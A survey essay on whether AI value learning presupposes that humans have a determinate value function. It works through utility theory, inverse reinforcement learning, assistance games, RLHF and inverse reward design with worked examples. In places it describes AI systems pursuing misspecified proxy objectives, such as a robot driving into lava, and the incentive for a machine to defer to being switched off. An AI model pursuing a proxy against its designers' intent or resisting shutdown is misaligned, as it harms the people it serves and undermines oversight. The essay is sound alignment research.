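# Whether value learning for AI presupposes a determinate human value function

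## What would it mean for human values to be a determinate function?

Value learning is the project of having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, such as their choices and their answers to questions, instead of having its designers write its objective by hand. Most of its methods are mathematical, and they usually include a symbol for the "true" reward or utility function that the system is trying to find. This function assigns numbers to situations or outcomes according to how much a person values them. Researchers disagree about whether people have such a function. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove theorems about "the human value function", a single function f from states of the world to numbers. Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that human values do not define a unique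 and static target for a machine to aim at.

### Why have a machine learn values?

The case for value learning starts from what goes wrong when people write objectives down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, begin with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved when his food did too. They then model a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them.

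One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and values the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best possible sum is 20, with each attribute at 5. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the objective. A machine that maximises this objective raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove more generally that, under stated conditions and provided a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off.

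Cross and colleagues consider a different kind of error, in which the machine's objective covers everything but gets a few states wrong. They assume a world with finitely many states, each scored between 0 and 1, and training that guarantees only a low rate of disagreement between the machine's scores and the human ones. They prove that if people rate no state as perfect, one misjudged state is enough to permit a disaster. In their example, a railway junction has two switches, and people score the four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting in which two trains crash, 0. A machine that copies the first three scores but gives the crash a 1 agrees with people on three of the four states and tries to bring about the crash. The theorem shows that such a function can meet the training guarantee, but not how often training would produce one.

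If nearly right is not good enough, an obvious thought is to let data do the specifying. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from an online series on the subject, describes that plan: machine learning is good at picking one hypothesis out of a vast number, so have it learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximise it. The plan is ambitious because it aims to outdo the person. A machine that imitates people can at best match them, whereas a machine with the right function could pursue what they care about more capably than they do. (The essay's author thought this probably the wrong thing to aim for.)

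### Rewards, policies and utilities

Much of the formal work describes choice over time with a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each step. A policy determines what an agent does in each situation. The standard task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

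Ines, an engineer, is deciding whether to move from her home town to a distant city for work. At the start of each year at home, she can stay or try to move. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and once in the city she remains there. Suppose a year at home is worth 6 to her, a year in the city is worth 10, and each attempt subtracts 5. If only one year counts, staying gives 6 and trying gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 5 = 4.2, so she should stay. Over three years, never trying gives 18, while a single attempt in the first year gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 18 − 5 = 22.6. The best policy is to try in the first year, try again in the second if the first attempt failed, and not try in the third, which gives 22.88.

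The MDP doesn't explain where the 6 and the 10 come from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known method of value learning, a program infers them by observing Ines. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects to the word "reward" here, because the number stands for the total subjective value of an outcome to a person, which in human psychology differs from reward. The objection matters if one hopes to learn why Ines values the city as well as how much.

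A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the outcome is a whole history, adding up its rewards gives a utility for it. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that not every utility function over histories can be written as a sum of rewards. Suppose Ines promised her brother years ago that she would stay until he finished school. Whether moving this year breaks a promise depends on what she said then, and the state "home" doesn't record it. A modeller can add the promise to the state, but only if they realise it is needed.

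### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The usual reason for supposing that a person's values take the form of a function is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It has four axioms about preferences over gambles, meaning outcomes with known probabilities attached. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the person finds at least one no worse than the other. Transitivity requires that if she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not reverse her preference between them.

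If her preferences meet all four, there is a utility function u such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The proof also gives a way to find the utilities. Suppose thriving in the city is Ines's best outcome and struggling there is her worst, and we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of staying at home is then the chance of thriving that would make a gamble between those two outcomes exactly as good to her as staying at home. If that chance is 70%, staying at home has a utility of 0.7.

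The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Had they been 100 and −200, home would have been 10, and every comparison between gambles would have stayed the same. The theorem therefore gives a function that is unique only up to positive rescaling, which means multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant and adding any constant to them all. Thriving is ten times as good as home on the second scale and less than one and a half times as good on the first, so neither ratio is a fact about Ines. Ratios of differences do not change with rescaling. On both scales, the step from home up to thriving is three sevenths of the step from struggling up to home.

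As Buchak states in the survey *Decision Theory*, the function exists if the preferences conform to the axioms. The theorem does not show that anybody's preferences do conform. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list ways people depart from the theory, including framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are worded differently), loss aversion and a tendency to misjudge very high and very low probabilities. They also cite experiments in which people leave some options unranked, contrary to completeness, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences. The axioms may still describe how a rational person would choose, but then the function belongs to an idealized Ines, and somebody has to argue that her values are those of the actual Ines, who has the job offer.

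A theorist can also make apparently inconsistent preferences satisfy the axioms by describing the options more finely. Suppose Ines prefers the city to her home town, her home town to a village, and the village to the city. No assignment of numbers can represent this cycle. But the cycle disappears if "the city when the alternative is home" and "the city when the alternative is the village" count as different outcomes. In another survey, *Decision Theory*, Thoma reports the worry that such redescription is always possible, so the axioms would exclude nothing. Several philosophers respond by restricting which differences may count. John Broome, for example, would separate two outcomes only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. For value learning, this means that a function that merely reproduces behaviour is easy to construct. One that assigns 1 to exactly what Ines did and 0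 to everything else would do so, but it is useless as an account of what she cares about.

### Five claims about Ines

The sentence "humans have a value function" can run together five claims.

- Representation: some function captures the person's values.
- Uniqueness: only one function does so, apart from rescaling.
- Priority: that function is already there before anyone asks about it or reflects on it.
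- Stability: it stays the same over time, whatever the AI does.
- Recoverability: available evidence can show which function it is.

A value function is determinate if representation, uniqueness and priority all hold, and it is also fixed if stability holds. Recoverability concerns the learner's evidence, so it can fail even when the function is determinate. Any of the five conditions can fail while the others hold, although this claim needs qualification for representation.

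Suppose Ines puts time with her ailing father ahead of everything, and salary matters only between options that are equal in that respect. She prefers staying at home on a good salary to staying on a poor one, and prefers either to leaving for the city. No gamble between the good salary at home and the city is exactly as good to her as the poor salary at home, because any chance of leaving her father, however small, makes the gamble worse. Her preferences violate continuity, so no utility function represents her choices among gambles. Strictly speaking, there is then no function for the other four claims to describe, but their counterparts hold for her ranking. She has only one, she had it before anyone asked, it will not change, and she can state it in a sentence. Values can therefore be definite without being a function of the required kind.

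Uniqueness fails if Ines's values are too incomplete. Suppose she ranks thriving above home and home above struggling, but has no view about how much risk of struggling she would accept for a chance of thriving. Scores of 1, 0.7 and 0 capture everything she values, and so do scores of 1, 0.2 and 0, though neither set is a rescaling of the other. If the job has a 50% chance of working out, the move scores 0.5, which is worse than home on the first set and better on the second. This can happen even if her ranking is long-standing, permanent and easy to discover.

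To see how priority could fail, imagine that Ines has never thought about living elsewhere and that nothing in her leans either way. The offer arrives, she deliberates, and she commits herself to a life built around her work. From that day one unchanging function captures her values, and she will tell anyone who asks what they are, but before that day there was no such function to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar view of preferences in general, arguing that people construct them from reasons and values when a choice comes up rather than reading them off an inner list. A sceptic may answer that Ines was always disposed to end up where she did. Priority would then hold in a weak sense, but only if every way of putting the question would have led her to the same commitment.

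It is easiest to imagine the stability condition failing. Suppose Ines has definite values at thirty, moves house on the advice of an AI system, and has different but equally definite values at forty. The advice has changed the standard one might use to judge it.

Recoverability fails if Ines stays in her town, never discusses the choice, and leaves no other evidence of why she stayed. She may love the town, or she may long for the city and dread the move. Her staying is consistent with both, even though there is a fact about which is true.

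Großmann divides the subject somewhat differently. His epistemic problem, finding out what people want, mostly concerns recoverability, and his dynamic problem, that the target moves, concerns stability. His normative problem, deciding what the target should be, covers both conflict between people and the question of uniqueness. These two are worth keeping apart because the question of uniqueness arises in Ines's case, which involves only one person.

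### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

A learner that does not know which function is true can consider several candidates and give each a probability. The probabilities add up to one because the learner assumes that exactly one candidate is true. If human values are indeterminate, however, no single function is the true one, so there is no fact for the probabilities to be about.

Whether Ines has a settled attitude to risk affects what a learner should do. On the two sets of scores above, home is worth either 0.7 or 0.2, with equal probability. Its expected score is therefore 0.45, and the learner recommends the risky move, which scores 0.5. If Ines has a settled attitude to risk that the learner doesn't yet know, this is a sensible bet, but asking her would improve it. The learner could then pick the better option in either case, for an expected score of 0.6. If she has no such attitude, asking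 can't reveal one, though it may prompt her to form one. The recommendation to move came from the equal weights, which the modeller chose.

The advice also depended on the scale. Under the theorem, doubling every number in the first set changes nothing, yet home then averages 0.8 against 0.75 for the move, so the advice flips. An uncertain learner has the same problem and needs some convention for comparing its candidates. Cross and colleagues adopt one for their finite world, where 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best for both person and machine. A convention is tolerable for hedging between hypotheses when one of them is right, but when none is, it partly determines the decision.

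*The Specification Trap* (2025) supports this point with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. His claim is about the values themselves, so it would hold even for someone who knew everything about them. If he was right, a machine that must act has to take weights from some other source, break ties arbitrarily, or hand each decision back to a person. Berlin's view is disputed, and by itself it may not rule out a determinate function. Ines could lack any common scale for family and work and still find, each time she has to choose, that one option is better overall.

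Some defenders of a true utility function try to assume less. In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant proposed ranking all possible sequences of actions, taking the best, and treating any function that makes it optimal as the one we want. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does, even if real people contradict themselves. Another participant found the replacement as obscure as the original, which seems right. The proposal gets its function by assuming an ordering, so it leaves open the original questions of whether there is one correct ordering (uniqueness) and whether it exists before anybody works it out (priority).

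Evidence cannot always show whether a person's values are indeterminate or only unknown. Suppose a learner has observed everything Ines will ever do and still cannot choose between two value functions. There may be a fact about which function is hers that her behavior does not reveal, or there may be no such fact. Arguments for indeterminacy therefore need more than a learner's failure to settle on one function.

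### Using a function without believing in it

A modeller can write down a true reward function without thinking that people have one. Decision theorists have long allowed for this. Thoma contrasts realists, who take utility to be a psychological quantity such as strength of desire, with constructivists, who take it to be a convenient way of recording preferences. On the constructivist reading, the 0.7 for home summarises Ines's choices between gambles and doesn't refer to anything further in her mind. Priority may still hold on this reading, since the preferences that the number summarises may have existed all along.

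In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would output for that person in their current state of mind. They call it questionable whether anyone also has a "true reward function" that would settle what an AI should do for that person however they change, but they reason as if it existed because they find it "a useful abstraction". Their notation therefore doesn't show that they believe human values are determinate.

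Whether the abstraction is harmless depends on the conclusion one uses it to draw. Researchers who argue for value learning measure damage by a function they assume the person has. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell posit a human utility function U, and Cross and colleagues posit f. At the railway junction this hardly matters, since any function with a claim to represent human values ranks the crash last, and the warning holds whichever of them one uses. It matters a great deal for Ines and the 50% job, because the candidate functions disagree there, and a machine that maximises one of them settles a question her values leave open.

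## What do methods that infer a reward function assume?

Methods of value learning differ mainly in what they treat as evidence, which can be a person's actions, her interactions with the machine, her choices between pairs of options, or a reward function she wrote herself. All of them model the evidence as partly produced by a true reward function, then infer that function from the evidence. It is easiest to see how much this assumes when a person's values don't have the form the method expects.

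### Behaviour as evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for rewards that would make a person's observed actions the best ones. Suppose Ines tries to move to the city in the first year and again in the second, fails both times, and stays home in the third. If she chose well, an attempt was worth making with two years left but not with one. Since an attempt has a 0.8 chance of success, its penalty must be between 0.8 and 1.6 times the difference in reward between a year in the city and a year at home. Yearly rewards of 10 for the city and 6 for home, with a penalty of 5 per attempt, fit her choices, and so do many other values.

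People make mistakes, so most versions assume only that Ines picks better actions more often than worse ones. They treat an action that no plausible reward function explains as a mistake. Such a program cannot return the result that she had no reward function, whatever the data. It would still return numbers if her brother had talked her into both attempts and she was simply tired in the third year.

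On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes two further limits. A robot that learns from a person's morning routine and naively maximises what it has learned will wash its own face and try to drink the coffee itself. The method also assumes that people act as though nobody were watching, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently to teach it.

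### Assistance games

An assistance game deals with both limits by treating the person and the machine as players with a shared goal. In the basic version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, they act in the same MDP, and a parameter θ fixes the reward function for both. The person sees θ at the start. The machine starts with only a probability distribution over θ and has to learn more from what the person does.

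The machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth 10 to Ines and a 40% chance to it being worth -10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it waits for Ines, and she stops it only when the action is bad, the expected value is 6. Hadfield-Menell says in the interview that this incentive requires the machine to be uncertain and the person's behaviour to carry information about what it is uncertain of. The expected value of 6 therefore depends on Ines knowing whether the action is good. If she has no view, whether she presses the switch gives the machine no information about θ, and the calculation no longer supports waiting.

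Hadfield-Menell calls the assumption that people observe θ "wrong but perhaps useful", and his defence of it depends on what θ stands for. If θ is something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, which describes what we would really want overall, it could plausibly stay the same over time. But its connection to anything people do would be very complicated, which would make it hard to recover from behaviour, and it would be odd to suppose that people know it. If θ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, their behaviour would be a better guide to it, but it would certainly change.

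A later version no longer assumes that people know θ from the start. Hadfield-Menell's example is a visitor from a society without tea or coffee, so her first choice of drink is little evidence of which she likes. She learns by trying both, and the machine learns by watching her. This is more realistic, but the model still assumes that the reward function she is learning about existed before her first sip.

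### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the developers then train the model to produce responses that score well on it. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

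When two responses have equal rewards, the probability of choosing either is one half. A reward difference of 0.69 gives the higher-reward response a probability of two thirds, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the full assumption that there exists a reward function r* that yields the right probability for every prompt and every pair of responses. This is demanding because the function has to reproduce how often people choose each option as well as which one they favour. For example, if people choose a over b two times in three and b over c two times in three, they have to choose a over c four times in five, because the odds multiply.

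Ines's preferences may instead run in a circle. Suppose she picks the city over home, home over the village, and the village over the city, each two thirds of the time, and the program sees every pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards must reproduce each option's overall share of wins. The city wins two thirds of its comparisons with home and one third of its comparisons with the village, so it wins half overall. The same is true of home and the village. Only equal rewards predict that every option wins half its comparisons, so the program gives all three the same score.

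Fitting the choices of someone who tossed a coin would produce the same scores. Ines isn't indifferent, though. She favours one side of every pair by two to one, but the fitted function predicts an even split each time. A designer who reads only the scores would mistake her conflict for indifference about where she lives.

If the circle is less symmetrical, the fit produces a definite ranking, which may be wrong. Suppose Ines picks the city over home nine times in ten and nothing else changes. The city now wins 62% of its comparisons on average, the village 50% and home 38%, and the fitted rewards follow that order. The fit therefore ranks the city above the village and the village above home, although she usually chooses the village over the city and home over the village. Ranking options by their average share of wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count, and *The Representation-Rationalizability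 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that Bradley–Terry training produces the same ranking.

Three raters with consistent rankings could also produce the two-thirds circle if one ranks city, home, village, another ranks home, village, city, and the third ranks village, city, home. The circle appears only when the program pools their answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that comparisons of two options cannot reveal such a mixture of raters, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. So the same data can come from one person with no function of the required kind or from several people who each have one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a pattern of preferences if and only if the pattern contains no such circle. It also proves that, under mild assumptions,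 a circle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

Some researchers have responded by giving up the scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) observes that several rivals of the Bradley–Terry model still give each response a single number and so rule out circles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites methods that estimate the probability of each preference directly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes Nash learning, in which two players each propose a response and the one that people prefer wins. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For Ines's symmetrical circle, that policy names each place a third of the time. Nash learning needs no reward function, but it does need a settled probability for each pair, so her preferences must still be definite before she answers any questions about them.

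Even without circles, a modeller has to decide how people's choices depend on a reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two answers for people who judge short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip that collects more reward while it lasts. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the first, since nothing bad has happened yet. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Their model predicts that people will prefer the escape, and it predicted real people's choices better in a grid-world task. Both models assume that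 an unobservable "ground-truth" reward function lies behind the choices, and the comparison shows that the function a program infers depends partly on how it assumes choices are related to reward.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as one more piece of evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function that works well on dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered, and drives into it because her function doesn't penalize lava.

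"Inverse Reward Design" begins with a reward design problem, which has four parts: a true reward function r*, a model of the training environment (an MDP without its rewards), a set of proxy rewards that the designer, Alice, could write, and a rule that gives the robot's behaviour under each proxy. Alice has to choose the proxy whose behaviour scores best on r*. In the inverse problem, the robot is given the other three parts but not r*. It is also given the proxy Alice chose and a set of candidate reward functions that is assumed to contain r*, and it has to work out which candidate is r*. The true reward is therefore part of the definition of the problem, so no result of the inference could cast doubt on its existence. If Alice has no true reward function, there is no reward design problem for the robot to invert.

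The link between the hidden function and the visible one is a model of Alice as a fairly good designer:

P(proxy | true reward, training MDP) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces).

The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. Suppose one proxy leads to training behaviour with a true value of 5 and another to behaviour with a true value of 3. If β is 1, Alice is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to write the better proxy, and if β is 0, she picks between them at random. The formula depends only on behaviour in training, so the proxy carries no information about situations that never came up in training.

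Bayes' theorem turns this around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on grass or lava. For a candidate list of weights w, the posterior is

P(w | proxy, training MDP) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w),

where φ lists the average feature counts of the behaviour that Alice's proxy produces in training. Z(w) adds up the same exponential term over every proxy she could have written. Without this division, a candidate that gave high marks to everything would look likely whatever she wrote. With it, a candidate gains only if her proxy did well compared with the alternatives.

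Z(w) is very hard to compute, because each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The second replaces Z(w) with a quantity from inverse reinforcement learning that sums over possible paths instead of possible proxies. With the second, the robot in effect works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers her rewards from the demonstrations. The more the robot trusts her as a designer, the larger β is.

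In both cases, no path in training touches lava, so the lava weight always multiplies a count of zero and drops out of the formula. Candidates that differ only in their lava weight therefore keep the relative probabilities they had before Alice wrote anything.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

A posterior over reward functions doesn't by itself make a robot careful. Suppose that reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct path takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of lava, while a detour takes 8 steps and avoids the lava. Crossing the lava subtracts either 0 or 20, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training without lava leaves those probabilities unchanged.

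| Route | If lava costs 0 | If lava costs 20 | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 6 | −14 | 4 | −14 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises expected value takes the direct path, which has an expected value of 4, over the detour, which has 2. It would take the detour only if it gave a probability above 0.2 to the possibility that the direct path scores −14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward over a posterior is the same as maximising the posterior's average reward function, so the robot acts as if it were certain of that average. They instead have the robot plan for the worst case, by drawing a sample of candidate reward functions from the posterior and choosing the path whose lowest score among them is highest. The robot then takes the detour, because its lowest score is 2 and the direct path's is −14.

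Worst-case planning, unlike expected-value planning, depends on which outcome counts as zero. In the table, zero is the outcome where the robot gets nothing and goes nowhere. If we instead measure each path against the detour, the direct path is either 4 better or 16 worse, so the robot avoids the worst case by taking the detour. If we measure each path against the direct path, the detour is either 16 better or 4 worse, so the robot avoids the worst case by driving across the lava.

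Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have to choose a reference point on which all the candidates agree. They try the robot's starting state, typical behaviour from training, and a quantity based on all available paths. Training behaviour worked best in their tests, and they attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Hadfield-Menell recalls on AXRP that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely until he found this problem. He concludes that if designers want a robot to act differently when it doesn't know what to do, they have to specify how.

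### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps they call Lavaland, where a simulated robot moves between cells in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate signal for each kind of terrain. One version just added lava to the test maps. In another, two sensors agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a robot that took its proxy literally could mistake lava for the target. In a harder set of tests, the robot saw only 50 noisy measurements per cell and had no signal for lava. The designer's proxy assigned a reward of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this proxy into a function of the measurements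 in two ways, by fitting it directly to 1,000 examples or by first training a classifier to label each cell as one of the three known terrains.

The robot that used inverse reward design and cautious planning entered lava less often in the simpler tests than a robot that took the proxy literally. It also avoided lava when the proxy was a direct function of the measurements. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, because it could label lava as the target before any reasoning about rewards began.

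These results suggest that treating a proxy as evidence can prevent one kind of accident. They can't show whether people have true reward functions, because the experimenters wrote the true reward themselves and no human designer took part. In the simpler tests, they drew the proxy at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that the method can work well only if its candidates include a reward function close to the true one, and that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

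### Asking the designer

Asking is a less wasteful way to handle uncertainty. In the lava example, a robot that could find out the true penalty first would take the direct path nine times in ten, for a reward of 6, and the detour otherwise, for a reward of 2. Its average reward would be 5.6, compared with 4 if it always took the direct path without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 1.6.

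*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the designer answer questions by choosing between reward functions. In its example, Alice tunes a shopping program until it buys the right flight, a $7 nonstop one. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but her final reward function leaves this out because the program never wrongly chose an overnight flight during tuning. The active method asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy an $8 daytime flight and one that would buy a $6 overnight flight. Neither is the best flight available, but choosing the $8 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight. In simulated tests, the method did better on new problems than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five small, randomly chosen questions. It still couldn't learn the weight of a feature that was missing from training, such as lava.

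*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by having the robot continue to ask questions after deployment. The robot groups the environments it meets into batches, asks a person questions about each batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In one simulation, with five environments and five questions per batch, the program identified the true reward exactly after 30 belief updates. When Liampas added unfamiliar features with each new batch, it needed about 40. The caution can also cause what Liampas calls "blindness to success", in which a robot gives certainty so much weight that it ignores its goal and stays where it is.

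Liampas also tried having the simulated person give one answer for a whole batch. The probabilities then never settled on a single reward function, even though he had built one into the simulation, so the failure was not evidence of indeterminate values.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which Alice writes a separate proxy reward for each environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot combines the proxies on the assumption that, given the true reward, each is independent of the others. This makes it unusually clear that the method takes the true reward to exist before the proxies. Suppose Alice had no view about grass until she designed for the first park, formed one there, and applied it to the second. Her proxies would agree because the first influenced the second, but the robot would treat them as two independent observations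 of a view she had held all along.

A related method combines proxy reward functions that disagree. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proves that following any reward function in the combined posterior does at least as well, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original proxies. This guarantee is a safeguard if there is one true reward behind the conflicting proxies, but it is undefined if there isn't.

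Both *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* and Mindermann and colleagues say that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". This allows for a designer who can't write down her reward function but can recognise better and worse behaviour. In their experiments, Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer's answers with the same formula that the program used to interpret them. Liampas also used a simulated person, and he concedes that a real one "doesn't know the true reward function either", which he presents as a practical difficulty in answering the questions.

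### When the designer has no view

Now suppose we replace the lava on the direct path with a row of painted stones that some children have laid out for a dead pet. The robot would roll over the stones without damaging them. Alice has never considered whether this matters, and nothing else she cares about settles the question.

A modeller can again give the stones a penalty of 0 or 20, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and can add a penalty of 10 or a thousand values in between. Every candidate is still a complete reward function with some number for the stones, and the probabilities represent uncertainty about which number is Alice's. The modeller can therefore represent that Alice's number is not yet known, but not that she has no number. If a candidate had no number for the stones, the direct path would have no total under that candidate, and the robot could not calculate the path's average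 or worst case across the candidates.

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 no longer describe Alice as she is. They could be a forecast of what she would decide if she thought about it, but the forecast might change with how the robot asks. The direct path's expected value of 4, which is calculated from them, loses its meaning too. Worst-case planning avoids this problem because it doesn't use the probabilities. It requires only a list of the costs that Alice could reasonably settle on. The detour is worth 2 whichever cost she chooses, and it leaves the stones alone until she has had a chance to think.

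That makes caution useful here, but for a different reason. With lava, the 4 extra steps protect against a fact that could turn out badly. With the stones, they postpone a decision, and nothing in Alice's reward function makes postponing it worth 4 steps. Perhaps she would mind having a robot decide such things for her, but that would be a further value, which the model leaves out. Caution also doesn't always postpone the decision. A planner that uses the direct path as its baseline would roll over the stones, and if every route crosses something on which Alice has no view, staying put is also a choice about what matters.

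The robot still assigns a value of 1.6 to asking Alice a question, as if she already had an answer to discover. She may well make up her mind only when asked, and the robot will then record her answer as evidence of what she had wanted from the beginning. If she answers differently next week, the observation model can only explain the difference as a mistake on one of the two occasions. As with Ines's circle, the method treats variation that comes from unsettled preferences as noise around a settled preference.

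### How common are these assumptions?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues looked for such assumptions in 94 papers on aligning AI with human values (*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 2026). They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. They also judged that 53% treated values as static, but their raters agreed on that question only 51% of the time, so the figure deserves little weight. The raters agreed much more often on preferences (86%) and utility maximisation (84%).

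The sample partly explains the 87% figure. Smart and colleagues started from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback, and kept those that dealt seriously with values. As they acknowledge, maximising a learned reward is built into that kind of training. Researchers can adopt the framework without believing that values are static or that people maximise a utility function, though Smart and colleagues argue otherwise. Carroll and colleagues reason with a true reward function while doubting that anyone has one, and an engineer can fit Bradley–Terry scores without any theory of the raters' minds. The counts show how widely the mathematics is used, but what it commits researchers to depends on what each method needs to do what its designers promise.

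| Method | Representation | Uniqueness | Priority | Stability | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, where the candidates recommend different actions | Yes, since the function has to explain past actions | From observation to use | Yes, where the candidates recommend different actions |
| Assistance games | Yes | Yes | Yes, and in the basic version the person knows the function | Yes, in the basic version | No |
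| Human feedback with Bradley–Terry | Yes, including how often people choose each option | Yes, one function for all raters | Only if the scores are to describe values that raters already had | From rating to use | Yes |
| Inverse reward design | Yes, by definition | Yes | Yes, since the function has to explain the proxy | From training to deployment | No |

Feedback training depends least on priority, the assumption that raters have values before they are asked. Raters who form their views while answering can still answer in a pattern that the model fits well, and the resulting scores will predict their answers. Assistance games and inverse reward design depend least on recoverability, the assumption that the true reward can be identified. A machine that can't identify it can still ask, defer or take a safer route, but its uncertainty about the reward relaxes only this assumption.

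## Can human behaviour show which values a person has?

Every method in the last section needs an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on her reward function, usually that she picks better actions more often than worse ones. But people also make systematic mistakes. Without information about which mistakes Ines makes, a learner has to infer both what she wants and how she acts on it from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour is not enough to separate the two.

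### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner combined with a reward function. The planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function R into a policy, so p(R) is how someone with that planner would behave if R were her reward function. The planner includes both the person's good sense and her biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They also give the learner a large advantage by assuming it has Ines's complete policy π. This policy specifies what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would add no information.

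Suppose Ines takes a second slice of cake at a family party, and would do so at any party. Most people would guess that she likes cake, cares somewhat about her health, and finds it hard to refuse what is in front of her. This explanation pairs a set of values with a way of acting on them. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three much stranger pairs, which they call degenerate, that produce exactly the same behaviour.

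| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Ines does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Taking the slice was the best thing she could have done |
| Contrary: always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Ines does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Taking the slice was the worst thing she could have done |
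| Indifferent: produces Ines's policy whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She doesn't care either way |

The indifferent planner would produce the same policy if any other reward function replaced the zeros, so Ines's behaviour is compatible with her loving cake, hating it or caring about something else. Unless the learner assumes something about her planner, even complete knowledge of her behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

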